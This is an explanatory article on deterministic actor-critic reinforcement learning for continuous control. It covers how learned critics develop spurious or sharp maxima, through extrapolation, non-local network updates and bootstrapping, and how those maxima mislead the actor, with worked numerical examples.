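# Spurious maxima and sharp peaks in learned critics over continuous actions

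## How does an actor choose continuous actions with a critic?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more numerical reward over time. Many of its best-known successes are in games, where the agent picks from a list of legal moves. A motor or a steering wheel accepts any value within a range, and such continuous actions need a different method. The usual one trains two neural networks together. The critic estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The actor outputs an action, and training moves that action towards higher estimates. However, the critic can be wrong over narrow ranges of actions, and the actor's output can end up in one of them.

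### States, rewards and the Q-function

Suppose a robot arm with seven joints has to reach a cup. The *state* s is everything that matters at one short time step, here the joint angles, the joint speeds and the position of the cup. The *action* a is a list of seven torques, one per joint, each between −1 (full force one way) and 1 (full force the other way). The arm moves, and the environment returns a new state s′ and a *reward* r. In this example, the reward is 1 minus the distance in metres from hand to cup, so it approaches 1 as the hand nears the cup. A *policy* is any rule that turns states into actions.

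One reward alone is a poor guide, because a torque that brings the hand nearer now may swing it past the cup a moment later. The quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value, and an arm that rests its hand on the cup forever earns a return of 10. Discounting changes the problem slightly, but Jaeger and Geiger (2023) explain in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it makes the return easier to learn by shrinking distant rewards, which vary a great deal from one attempt to the next.

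The *action-value function*, or Q-function, Qπ(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on. The action a need not be the one that π would have picked. The value does depend on π, though: the same elbow torque is worth more if a competent policy takes over afterwards. This expected return is the *true value* of the action, and it obeys a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

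Qπ(s,a) = E[ r + γ Qπ(s′, π(s′)) ]

In words, the value of an action is the reward it earns at once plus the discounted value of what the policy does next.

### Why a table works for three commands and fails for seven torques

Suppose the arm accepts only three commands: lift, hold and lower. A table with a row for each state and a column for each command can store the Q-values. The best command in a state is the one with the largest value in that row, for example hold at 6.8 when the other two are at 5.2 and 4.9. If there are too many states for a table, a neural network can replace it. In the standard design, the network takes in the state and outputs one estimate per command, so a single pass is enough to find the maximum.

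A table of action values has one column per action, so it can't cover continuous torques. Dividing each torque's range into a few settings helps little, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of joints. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) gives the example of a seven-joint arm, where only three settings per joint make 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Eleven settings per joint make more than 19 million. Dividing the range also ignores which torques are close together, since in a table the column for a torque of 0.4 is no more related to the column for 0.5 than to the column for −1.

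One could instead keep the torques continuous and search for the ones that maximise the critic's output. That search would have to start afresh at every time step, and Lillicrap and colleagues judged it too slow to be practical with large networks, though a few methods do run it. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proposed a substitute that needs less computation. They keep a policy network and, at each state it meets, nudge its output in the direction that increases Q.

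That policy network is the actor, μ(s), with weights φ. It takes the state and outputs seven torques. The critic, Q(s,a), with weights θ, takes the state and the torques and outputs one number. After training, the arm can run on the actor alone.

### Fitting the critic

Nobody knows the true values, so the critic learns from the Bellman equation. Its loss is

L(θ) = E[ (Q(s,a) − y)² ], with y = r + γ Q′(s′, μ′(s′))

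Here Q′ and μ′ are *target networks*, slowly changing copies of the critic and the actor. The *temporal-difference error* is the difference between the estimate Q(s,a), made before a time step, and the better-informed target y, made after it. Suppose a recorded torque earned a reward of 0.6, and the target networks estimate the next state's value as 7.0. Then y = 0.6 + 0.9 × 7.0 = 6.9. If the critic's estimate for that torque was 6.0, the training step raises it towards 6.9.

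The target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, which is called *bootstrapping*. This lets the critic learn from single steps, without waiting for an attempt to finish. It also keeps old data useful, because y depends on what the current actor would do in s′, not on what an earlier actor did there. However, bootstrapping also passes errors from one estimate to another. If the target networks had valued the next state at 8.0 when 7.0 was right, y would have been 7.8 instead of 6.9, and 0.9 of the mistake would have passed into the estimate for the earlier action.

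*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows how the critic's errors accumulate. If an error δ remains after each update, the critic estimates the expected discounted sum of r − δ instead of r. A leftover error of 0.1 at every step adds up to 1 with γ = 0.9 and to 10 with γ = 0.99, a common choice in practice. Lillicrap and colleagues compared their trained critics' estimates with the returns the actors earned. The estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, although the actors still learned good behaviour there.

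### Pushing the actor

The actor's weights follow the *deterministic policy gradient*:

∇φJ ≈ E[ ∇aQ(s,a) at a = μ(s) × ∇φμ(s) ]

J is the policy's expected return. The factor ∇aQ(s,a) is a list of seven slopes, one per joint, each giving how fast the critic's estimate rises as that joint's torque increases. The factor ∇φμ(s) gives how fast each torque changes with each of the actor's weights. By the chain rule, their product gives how fast the estimate changes with each weight, and the update moves the weights in the direction that increases the estimate.

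Silver and colleagues proved that with the true Q-function this is the exact gradient of the expected return. Changing the policy also changes which states the arm reaches, but the proof shows that the gradient needs no separate term for this. In practice the gradient is approximate, because averaging over states that earlier policies visited drops a term and a learned critic replaces the true function. Silver and colleagues warned that with a learned critic the update may not point in a direction that increases the return. They found that the replacement is harmless if the critic's action gradient is linear in certain features of the actor and the fitting minimises the error in that gradient. The temporal-difference loss instead compares values, and only at recorded actions, while the actor uses the critic's action gradient at actions it chooses itself.

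Lillicrap and colleagues put the pieces together in an algorithm called DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). At each time step the arm applies the actor's torques plus some random noise, so that it tries new movements, and the algorithm stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a *replay buffer*, a large memory that drops its oldest entries when full. Then comes one update:

1. Draw a batch of transitions from the buffer at random. Fujimoto and colleagues used 100. Consecutive moments of one reach resemble each other closely, and random draws break up that resemblance.
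2. Compute y for each transition, hold it fixed, and take one gradient step on θ that shrinks the average squared gap between Q(s,a) and y.
3. Feed the same states to the actor, which outputs its present torques. Take the critic's slopes at those torques, multiply by ∇φμ(s), average over the batch and take one step on φ. The recorded torques play no part here.
4. Move the target networks a small fraction of the way towards the current ones, 0.005 in the experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues.

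The slow copies in the last step help keep learning stable. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the delay on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the critic's estimates became more volatile but still settled as long as the actor stayed fixed. The estimates diverged once the actor was learning from them. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed updating the actor once for every two critic updates, so that it follows a critic with smaller errors.

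### One actor for all states

The actor μ is a single network trained to maximise the average of Q(s, μ(s)) over states. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes this as amortization, meaning that one network learns to predict the solutions of many related optimisation problems, one per state, and so spreads the computation of solving them. This is cruder than running gradient ascent separately for each state, which would start from some torques and follow the critic's slope to a maximum.

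The consequence shows up in a short calculation. After a plain gradient step of size η on a batch of N states, the actor's output at any state s changes by approximately

Δμ(s) ≈ (η/N) Σᵢ K(s,sᵢ) ∇aQ(sᵢ, μ(sᵢ)), with K(s,sᵢ) = ∇φμ(s)ᵀ∇φμ(sᵢ)

The matrix K measures how strongly the two states share weights. So the torques at s move along a blend of the slopes at all the sampled states. If the cup is on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half, and the actor has not yet learned to tell the cases apart, the slopes partly cancel. The critic also changes while the actor learns. The actor therefore only approximates ascent on the critic, and at a given state it may stop short of the top or even move downhill for a while. But Amos warns that a stronger optimiser can exploit optimistic errors in the value network and do worse on the real system.

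A stochastic actor, like the one in *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution over torques and samples its action from it. Its objective includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness, so each update moves the distribution towards one proportional to exp(Q) and keeps some probability on actions that are nearly as good as the best.

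### The landscape over actions

When the state and the other six torques are fixed, the critic's estimate is a curve over the elbow torque alone. This curve, or its counterpart over all seven torques, is the *landscape*. For example, the estimate might be 3 at torque −1, climb to a broad hill of height 5 at −0.4, sink back to 3 at 0.2, climb steeply to a narrower hill of height 7 at 0.5, and return to 3 at 0.8, where it stays up to torque 1.

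Both hilltops are *local maxima*, since no nearby torque has a higher estimate. The one at 0.5 is also the *global maximum*, the highest point in the whole range. The *action gradient*, ∇aQ(s,a), is the slope of the curve. If each hill is shaped like a cosine wave, the slope at −0.1 is about −5, so ascent lowers the torque and ends at −0.4. At 0.3 the slope is about +18, and ascent ends at 0.5. The torques from which ascent reaches a given top form its *basin*, and the valley at 0.2 is the border between the two basins. The slope at −0.1 does not indicate that a higher hill exists.

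*Curvature* is the rate at which the slope changes, or the second derivative. It is negative at a hilltop, where missing the top by a small distance d lowers the critic's value by about ½ × |curvature| × d². The broad hill has a curvature of about −27 at its top and the narrow one about −220, so a torque that misses by 0.05 lowers the value by 0.03 on the broad hill and 0.27 on the narrow one. With seven torques, the second derivatives fill a 7 × 7 table called the *action Hessian*, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along seven perpendicular directions. A peak can be broad in one direction and narrow in another. Critics built from rectified linear units, the kind that Fujimoto and colleagues used, have landscapes of flat facets joined at creases. The second derivative is zero on every facet, so for these critics curvature has to mean the change of slope over some finite distance.

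The *Lipschitz constant* is the largest value of |Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂)| / ‖a₁ − a₂‖ over all pairs of actions. For a smooth curve it equals the steepest slope, which here is about 21, halfway up the narrow hill. Bounding it limits how much a hill can rise over a given width. With a constant of 5, the curve could rise by at most 1.5 between torques 0.2 and 0.5, where it rises by 4 in the drawing. Curvature can still be large under such a bound. For example, the ripple 0.01 sin(100a) has a slope of at most 1, but its curvature reaches 100.

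### Online and offline learning

DDPG as described learns *online* because the arm acts with its current actor and the new transitions feed the next updates. It is also *off-policy*, since the buffer mixes data from many earlier versions of the actor. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines *offline* reinforcement learning as learning from a fixed dataset without collecting more data. These terms are easy to confuse because off-policy methods often still gather new data, and "batch reinforcement learning" can mean either that setting or the offline one. In principle, any off-policy algorithm, including DDPG, can run offline if the buffer is filled once and never added to.

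Trial runs on a real arm can be slow or dangerous. Even where they are feasible, existing data may be preferable in complex domains that need large datasets to generalise well, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026). Fixed data has a problem that Jaeger and Geiger call compounding error. Recordings of a skilled operator contain no bad approaches to the cup, so a slightly wrong torque takes the arm into a state the data don't cover, where the next torque is likely to be worse.

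Online and offline training also differ in how the critic's mistakes get corrected. Suppose the critic overrates an elbow torque of 0.5. Online, the actor drifts towards 0.5, the arm makes the movement and misses the cup, and the low reward enters the buffer, where later updates can use it to lower the estimate. Offline, the arm never makes the movement, so the estimate can stay too high throughout training.

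## When is a maximum of the critic spurious, and when is it sharp?

In the 2018 paper that introduced TD3, an improved version of DDPG, Fujimoto and colleagues warned that deterministic policies "can overfit to narrow peaks in the value estimate". The warning concerns the critic's training target, which depends on a single next action. If that action sits on a narrow false peak, the error enters the target. TD3 therefore adds a little noise to the action, which makes the target an average over nearby actions.

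The warning combines two properties of a peak, that it is narrow and that it is wrong. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *SPAR* that a critic's false high values typically take the form of sharp peaks with high curvature, but they state this as background to their method and don't measure it there. Either property can occur without the other, so a remedy that flattens every narrow peak also flattens the real ones.

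### Spurious: a comparison with the true value

A *spurious maximum* is a local or global maximum of the learned critic with no maximum of the true value nearby. The two locations need not match exactly, since a critic peak at torque 0.01 is a negligible error when the true peak is at 0.

Deciding whether a maximum of the critic is spurious requires the true value, and one way to get it is to design a task where it is known. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a continuous bandit, a task with one state and one step, so an action's true value is its expected reward. The action is a number between −1 and 1, and the true value is a sum of two bell curves, centred on −0.5 and 0.5, with −0.5 the better target.

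The other way is to measure returns. Fujimoto and colleagues averaged the estimates of DDPG's critic over 10,000 states on Hopper and on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and compared them with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy. The critic's estimates were clearly too high. This comparison covers only actions that the actor chooses, so it gives the size of the error but not the shape of the landscape around those actions. To map the shape, one would have to reset the simulator to the same state repeatedly and run many episodes from each of many neighbouring actions.

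### Sharp: a property of one function

A *sharp peak* is a maximum that is strongly curved and spans a narrow range of actions. One can test for it without knowing the true value by moving the action a short distance and measuring how far the critic's estimate falls. Both the critic and the true value can have sharp peaks.

Whether a peak is narrow depends on how precisely actions are chosen or carried out. A peak 0.04 wide is narrow for an actor that explores with noise of standard deviation 0.1, as in the TD3 experiments, but wide for a motor that is accurate to 0.001.

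### The four combinations

A maximum is easy to find when it is real and broad. In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) plotted the critic for an inverted pendulum, a pole that a moving cart has to balance. The landscape has a simple shape, which they call convex, and a single actor is enough to find the best action.

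Even so, a real, broad maximum can be suboptimal. *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL* (2017) describes a one-step task with two action dimensions, whose reward has a large suboptimal hill and a smaller optimal one. DDPG quickly converged to a local maximum. The suboptimal hill is a real feature of the reward, so an actor that stops there has failed even though the maximum is not spurious.

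Real, sharp maxima occur in tasks that need precision. Jain and colleagues give the example of inserting a peg, where only a small region of actions has a high value. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives an artificial example where the reward is positive only for actions in a narrow interval around 0.5 and zero elsewhere. This reward has zero slope at almost every action, so even a critic that matched it perfectly would give an actor no direction to move in.

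The TD3 warning and *SPAR* describe maxima that are both spurious and sharp. The critic has a narrow spike over a few actions where the true value has none.

A spurious maximum can also be broad, if the critic overrates a wide band of actions by a similar amount. Such a critic has no steep or strongly curved regions, so a search for sharp peaks will miss the maximum.

Underestimates can also create spurious maxima. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) plots a true critic for a one-dimensional bandit and a lower bound on it. The bound has a local maximum, and a stochastic actor that follows the bound gets stuck there while the spread of its actions shrinks.

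### Maxima at the edge of the range

The maxima above lie inside the action range and have a slope of zero at the top. At the edge of the range, the critic can have a maximum while it is still rising, because no larger torque is available.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) links many spurious maxima to extrapolation. ReLU networks tend to continue in a straight line beyond their data, so a critic whose value is rising at the edge of the data tends to keep rising past it. The paper reports that the recorded actions in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, average about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum length, while the actions that maximise the learned critic almost always lie at the boundary of the action space. This doesn't show that every such maximum is spurious, because full force is the best action in some tasks.

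Suppose the true value is 1 − (a − 0.8)², with its peak at 0.8, and the data cover only torques from −0.5 to 0.5. A critic that fits the data and then continues in a straight line has a slope of 0.6 beyond 0.5 and reaches 1.21 at torque 1, where the true value is 0.96. This maximum is spurious and 0.25 too high, but the critic has zero curvature there and a gentler slope than the true function has elsewhere, so a limit on steepness would not remove it.

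### A narrow bump on a broad hill

Take a single state, one torque a between −1 and 1, and the true value 1 − a². The best torque is 0, and it is worth 1. Suppose the critic has learned this function exactly, apart from one false bump of height 0.5 and standard deviation 0.02 at torque 0.6:

Q(a) = 1 − a² + 0.5 exp( −(a − 0.6)² / (2 × 0.02²) )

At 0.6 the true value is 0.64 and the bump adds 0.5, so the critic's value is 1.14. This is higher than the value of 1 at the true peak, so the critic's global maximum is now on the bump. The maximum is at 0.599 rather than 0.6 because the true function slopes down to the right there. The curvature at the maximum is about −1,250, compared with −2 for the true function.

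The training loss barely registers the bump. If the data cover the range uniformly, the bump adds this much to the mean squared error:

½ × ∫ 0.25 exp( −(a − 0.6)² / 0.02² ) da = ½ × 0.25 × 0.02√π ≈ 0.0044

For comparison, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the targets would add 0.01 to the mean squared error. If the recorded actions instead follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, only about 2 in 1,000 fall between 0.56 and 0.64, and the bump adds about 0.0002.

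The bump shows up much more clearly in the slope. Its steepest slope is (0.5/0.02) × e^(−1/2) ≈ 15.2, while the true function is never steeper than 2. With the hill included, the critic's slope reaches about 14.0 on the bump's left side and 16.4 on its right.

The bump's basin is much wider than the bump. To the left of the bump, ascent moves away from it, towards 0, until the bump's upward slope outweighs the hill's downward slope. The two balance where

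2a = 1,250 × (0.6 − a) × exp( −(0.6 − a)² / 0.0008 )

which gives a ≈ 0.542. Ascent from any torque above this ends on the bump. That is 0.458 of a range of length 2, or about 23%, although the bump itself (two standard deviations either way) spans only 4%.

Most of the basin lies to the right of the bump, where the critic is almost perfectly accurate. At 0.9 its slope is −1.8, which is correct and moves the actor towards the true optimum at 0. But the bump stops the actor at 0.599, where it earns about 0.64 instead of 1.

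The one-dimensional example overstates the share of starting actions that end up at the bump. With two or more torques, most paths to the true peak would go around the bump, so its basin would cover a much smaller share of the range. The calculation also assumes small steps on a fixed critic, and an actor that takes large steps could jump over a bump this thin.

Online data greatly increase how much the bump adds to the loss. If the actor outputs 0.6 and explores with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the bump adds about 0.035 to the loss under the new data, about 175 times as much as before.

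If the bump is widened to a standard deviation of 0.2 at the same height, it adds 0.044 to the loss under uniform data, ten times as much as before, so training is more likely to correct it. But the critic's steepest slope is now only about 3, and the actor reaches the critic's single maximum, at 0.51, from every starting torque and earns 0.74.

### Two gaps

The example needs two measures of failure. Jain and colleagues define the *suboptimality gap* as the critic's highest value minus its value at the actor's action:

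Δ = maxₐ Q(s,a) − Q(s,μ(s))

(Their formula has arg max, which would give an action rather than a value, but they clearly mean max.) The gap measures how well the actor searches the critic. It is positive when the actor settles on a local maximum below the global one, and *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) lists this tendency among the drawbacks of using an actor.

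The *exploitation gap* is the critic's estimate for the actor's chosen action minus that action's true value, Q(s,μ(s)) − Qπ(s,μ(s)).

The actor on the narrow bump has found the critic's global maximum, so its suboptimality gap Δ is zero, but its exploitation gap is 0.50. An actor that starts at 0.3 ends at 0, the best possible action, with an exploitation gap of zero and a suboptimality gap of 0.14. Judged by Δ alone, the second actor looks worse, although it takes the better action.

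Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove an identity that connects these quantities to the return the actor actually loses. In a one-step task, write q for the true value, a* for the best action and â for the actor's action. Then

q(a*) − q(â) = [Q(â) − q(â)] + [q(a*) − Q(a*)] + [Q(a*) − Q(â)]

The first bracket is the exploitation gap, the second is the amount by which the critic underestimates the best action, and the third is what Jin and colleagues call the optimization error, which is at most Δ. On the narrow bump, the numbers are 0.36 = 0.50 + 0 − 0.14. The actor searches the critic perfectly, which makes the third term negative, but it still loses 0.36. Over many time steps, the lemma sums each term along the trajectory.

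Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit that has discrete actions, where each action's value is estimated by averaging its recorded rewards. If every action is truly worth zero, the policy that picks the highest average has no positive optimization error, but it picks whichever action was luckiest, and luck affects the average most when an action was tried only once. They call this *spurious correlation*, because the choice of action and the error in its estimate come from the same data.

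An actor can also stop at a spurious maximum with almost no exploitation gap. If the ripple from the previous section replaces the bump, the critic becomes Q(a) = 1 − a² + 0.01 sin(100a), which is within 0.01 of the truth at every torque. But the ripple is steep enough to cancel the hill's slope wherever |a| is below about 0.5. Gradient ascent from a = 0.9 stops near 0.44, where the critic overrates the action by only 0.005 and the actor earns 0.80. The whole loss comes from gradient ascent failing to reach the critic's global maximum.

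| Critic | Start | Ascent ends at | Suboptimality gap | Exploitation gap | True value earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bump | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Narrow bump | 0.3 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 1 |
| Broad bump | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Ripple | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.80 |

A smooth upper bound can be close to the true critic in value but have the wrong slope, so it can still have spurious maxima. For example, adding 0.01 to the rippled critic makes it a smooth upper bound that stays within 0.02 of the true critic and keeps its spurious maxima. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* argues that a smooth upper bound can't both follow the true critic closely near an action and have a spurious maximum at that action. This is right if the two functions touch there, because a bound that touches from above must have the same slope.

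### Searching harder

One way to shrink Δ is to search the critic more thoroughly. *The problem with DDPG* (2019) replaces the actor's gradient step with such a search. It draws N random actions, scores them with the critic and trains the actor towards the best one. On the narrow-bump critic, this would usually find the true peak if N were small and the bump if N were large. The estimate exceeds 1 on only about 1.6% of the range, all on the bump. Ten uniform draws hit that strip about 15% of the time, and a hundred draws about 81%.

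*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) reports the same pattern in robot control. It tests a method that draws N candidate actions for MolmoAct2, a policy that turns images and instructions into movements, and executes the one the critic scores highest. As N grew, the predicted advantage of the chosen candidate over the average one rose steadily, but the success rate collapsed on all four suites of test tasks. Among the tasks with any successes, N = 4 was already the best setting. The paper attributes this to a larger N favouring unusual candidates whose values the critic happens to overestimate. The same critic did help methods that made only small corrections to the policy's actions.

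The result doesn't carry over to every critic. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses best-of-n selection as the oracle against which it judges several ways of steering a policy with the critic's gradient. One of the gradient methods reached the highest value estimates of all but did not perform well, and its actions were the farthest from both the dataset and the oracle's choices. Both papers show a large exploitation gap on actions far from the data. Neither result shows whether the critic's false high values were narrow peaks or broad plateaus.

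## Why do trained critics have spurious maxima?

The temporal-difference loss fits the critic's values at recorded actions but has no term for the slopes, which are all that the actor uses. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) adds the action gradient to the critic's training objective, on the grounds that a small temporal-difference error does not guarantee a critic that steers the actor well. Fitting values but not slopes is one of several causes of spurious maxima, and these causes can act together.

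### Values fix the slope only along the data

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RetraQ*, work out how much of the slope a critic's values can determine. In their example the action has two components, u and v, and every recorded action has v = 0, as if an operator had never used the second joint. Two critics fit such data equally well:

Q₁ = u + 0.75v and Q₂ = u − 0.75v

Both functions equal u wherever v = 0, so no number of recordings could distinguish them. Both have slope 1 along the data, but across the data one has slope 0.75 and the other −0.75.

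In general, suppose the recorded actions form a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the action space. Two critics that agree everywhere on a patch of this surface must have the same slopes along it, because they take the same values on every path within the patch. Now let n be any vector perpendicular to the surface at some point, and let Π(a) be the point of the surface nearest to a. Adding n·(a − Π(a)) to a critic doesn't change the fit, because this function is zero on the surface, but it changes the critic's gradient at the chosen point by n. The critic can therefore have any perpendicular slope there and still match the data exactly.

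This produces a spurious maximum when, for example, the true value is u − v² and both torques lie between −1 and 1. The true value equals u on the data, so Q₁ fits it perfectly there and the training loss is zero throughout. The best action is (1, 0), which is worth 1. But gradient ascent on Q₁ ends at (1, 1), where the critic's estimate is 1.75 and the true value is 0.

Recorded actions rarely lie exactly on a surface. Liu and colleagues show that if they lie within δ of it, the critic's slope across this thin layer can still change by ε/δ without changing its value at any recorded action by more than ε. The slopes of Q₁ and Q₂ differ by 1.5, so their values differ by 1.5|v|. If all the recorded v lie within 0.02 of zero, the difference is at most 0.03 on the data. If the recorded v reach out to 0.1, the difference reaches 0.15, which is easier to detect during training.

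Noise in the targets makes small disagreements hard to detect. Suppose the targets carry random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the buffer holds 100 actions for nearby states. If the recorded v have a standard deviation of 0.02, a straight-line fit estimates the slope in v with a standard error of 0.1/(0.02 × √100) = 0.5. TD3's exploration noise gives v a standard deviation of 0.1, which reduces the standard error to 0.1. Offline data from a deterministic controller contain no such variation in v.

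The slope error can exceed ε/δ. Liu and colleagues point out that this ratio describes one way of building a second critic, and a critic that wiggles between the recorded actions can have a larger slope error. Even the slope along the surface is certain only if the critic is exactly right over a whole patch. Being right at a finite number of samples, or nearly right everywhere, is not enough, as the ripple in the previous section showed.

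The argument proves that a critic can fit the data and still have a wrong slope, but not that training will produce such a critic, because Q₀ = u fits the same data with no slope across them. Which of these critics training produces depends on the network, and above all on how an update at one action changes the estimates at others.

### An update at one action changes the others

A table stores each value separately, so raising one entry leaves the rest alone. A network stores all its estimates in the same weights. Write x for a state and action in the training batch and x′ for any other state and action. One small gradient step on x changes the estimate at x′ by approximately

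ΔQ(x′) ≈ η (y − Q(x)) k(x,x′), with k(x,x′) = ∇θQ(x)·∇θQ(x′)

The number k is called the *neural tangent kernel*, and it is the critic's counterpart of the matrix K in the actor's update. (The step size η here includes the factor of 2 from the squared loss.) If k is positive, an update that raises the estimate at x also raises it at x′, whether or not the estimate at x′ should rise.

*The problem with DDPG* includes an experiment that tests for this effect when all actions are equally good. The paper's basic task is one-dimensional. The agent starts at position 0, moves by at most 0.1 per step in either direction, and earns a reward when it steps to the left of 0, which ends the episode. The drift experiment removes the reward and the episode endings, so every action in every state has a true value of zero, and trains DDPG on states and actions drawn at random. The actor and the critic both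 start with outputs close to zero, so neither needs to change much.

Across ten random seeds, the actor quickly drifted to the limit of its range, ending at either 0.1 in every state or −0.1 in every state. The critic's largest value oscillated briefly and then settled. The true value is flat, so any maximum that drew the actor to the limit was spurious.

The critic's early behaviour shows why spurious maxima form. With no reward, the target is γ times an earlier estimate, so its magnitude can't exceed that of the largest estimate the critic already gives. If each update changed Q only at the sampled action, the critic's largest value could not grow. The paper attributes the growth it reports to non-local updates, since raising Q at one input may raise the global maximum elsewhere.

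The same mechanism contributes to the overestimation that Fujimoto and colleagues studied, but *The problem with DDPG* states that "this bias does not play a key role here". That is plausible because the actor needs only a slope with a consistent sign, not a high estimate. Popular optimisers such as Adam also rescale the gradient, so a tiny slope can move an actor about as fast as a steep one.

The drift matters less once there is a reward to find. In the full task, the actor drifted to the right, away from the reward, in about half of the runs, yet only about 1% of runs failed when the agent took a random action 10% of the time. All the runs that found the reward within the first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87% of those that had not found it after 1,600. In one failed run, a finer-scale plot of the critic showed a strong local maximum at the actor's action and a valley between that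 maximum and the rewarded actions. So a drift that begins without any reward can determine which maximum the actor later ends up at, but this evidence comes from a tiny task with a sparse reward. In a task that rewards every step, the critic's real slopes would probably outweigh the accidental ones much sooner.

### Straight lines beyond the data

An update can also change the estimates for distant actions. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, w·x + b). Along a straight line of inputs, a unit in the first layer switches on or off at most once. Units in deeper layers can switch more often, but only a finite number of times. Past the last switch, the whole network is exactly linear along that line. A linear function on a box of torques has its maximum in a corner, with every torque at one of its limits.

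Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, computed the kernel k for a two-layer ReLU network with two inputs and 10,000 hidden units. An update that raised the output at the point (0.1, 0.2) raised it about 4.5 times as much at the distant point (4, 4). That point is well outside a torque range of −1 to 1, so the factor would be smaller for actions within that range. But their experiments on D4RL tasks showed the consequence inside the range too, since the action that maximised the critic always moved to the border of the action set.

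*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* reports a similar finding on four D4RL datasets. The paper trained a critic on each, using the recorded next action in the target instead of an actor's choice, and only then trained a policy to maximise that critic. The table gives the average length of the action vector as a fraction of the maximum length.

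| Dataset | Recorded actions | Actions that maximise the critic |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium (one-legged robot) | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| pen-cloned (robot hand turning a pen) | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse (four-legged robot, small maze) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-ultra-diverse (the same robot, very large maze) | 0.81 | 0.98 |

If each torque were drawn uniformly from its range, the fraction would be a little under 0.6. A fraction of 0.99 means that nearly every torque is at a limit, so these maxima lie close to the corners. Layer normalization, a rescaling of each layer's output, changed none of the fractions by more than 0.01. No actor took part in fitting the critic, so the maxima at the limits can't come from an actor that fed its own choices back into the targets. They come from the fit to the recorded actions and from the network's behaviour beyond those actions.

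The same paper fits a ReLU network to the distance from the origin in two dimensions, using only points within 0.5 of the origin, and reports "catastrophic overestimation" outside that disc. The true function also rises outside the disc, but the paper counts any value above those in the data as overestimated, because an offline actor cannot check whether the higher value is real. The experiment therefore shows that the network continues an upward trend, but not that the trend is wrong.

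Linear extrapolation explains maxima at the limits of the action range. It can't by itself explain an interior peak, because the estimate must rise and then fall, and a ReLU network changes slope only where its linear pieces meet. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the sharp peaks they describe to extrapolation, again without a measurement. The paper on infeasible actions distinguishes gaps between clusters of recorded actions from the region outside all the clusters. It argues that errors are much harder to control outside, where no data on the far side constrain the estimate.

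### An overestimate enters the targets of earlier states

So far each mistake has stayed with the state in which it arose. Bootstrapping carries it to other states. Take the narrow bump from the previous section and suppose the actor sits on it in state s′, where the critic's estimate is 1.14 and the true value 0.64. With γ = 0.9, the target for the action that led to s′ is too high by

0.9 × (1.14 − 0.64) = 0.45

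If the critic fits that target, the error another step earlier is 0.9 × 0.45 ≈ 0.41, and ten steps back it is about 0.17. With γ = 0.99, the error ten steps back would still be 0.45.

The target depends on the critic's value at a single next action, so a bump at any other action in s′ doesn't affect it. A false peak therefore doesn't distort the values of other states until an actor reaches it.

Bootstrapping can also make a spurious peak wider or narrower, depending on how strongly the action affects the next state. In s′ the error was a bump about 0.08 wide in torque. In the state before, it covers all the torques that lead to places where the actor's action falls on the bump. Suppose those places form a band 2 cm wide, and one extra unit of torque moves the hand 10 cm further. Then the critic overestimates torques over a range of 0.2 by up to 0.45, which creates a new spurious maximum,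 wider and gentler than the one that caused it. If a unit of torque moved the hand by 50 cm instead, the new maximum would be only 0.04 wide.

The actor's updates favour actions that the critic overestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues compare two small steps the actor could take, one up the critic's slope and one up the slope of the true value. The critic's estimate is at least as high after the first step as after the second, while the true value is at least as high after the second as after the first. So if the critic's estimate is right on average, or too high, after the step up the true slope, it must be too high after the step up the critic's slope, which is the one the actor takes. Random errors that cancel out over all actions therefore do not cancel at the actor's action. Fujimoto and colleagues greatly reduced this overestimation by training two critics and using the lower of their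 estimates in the target.

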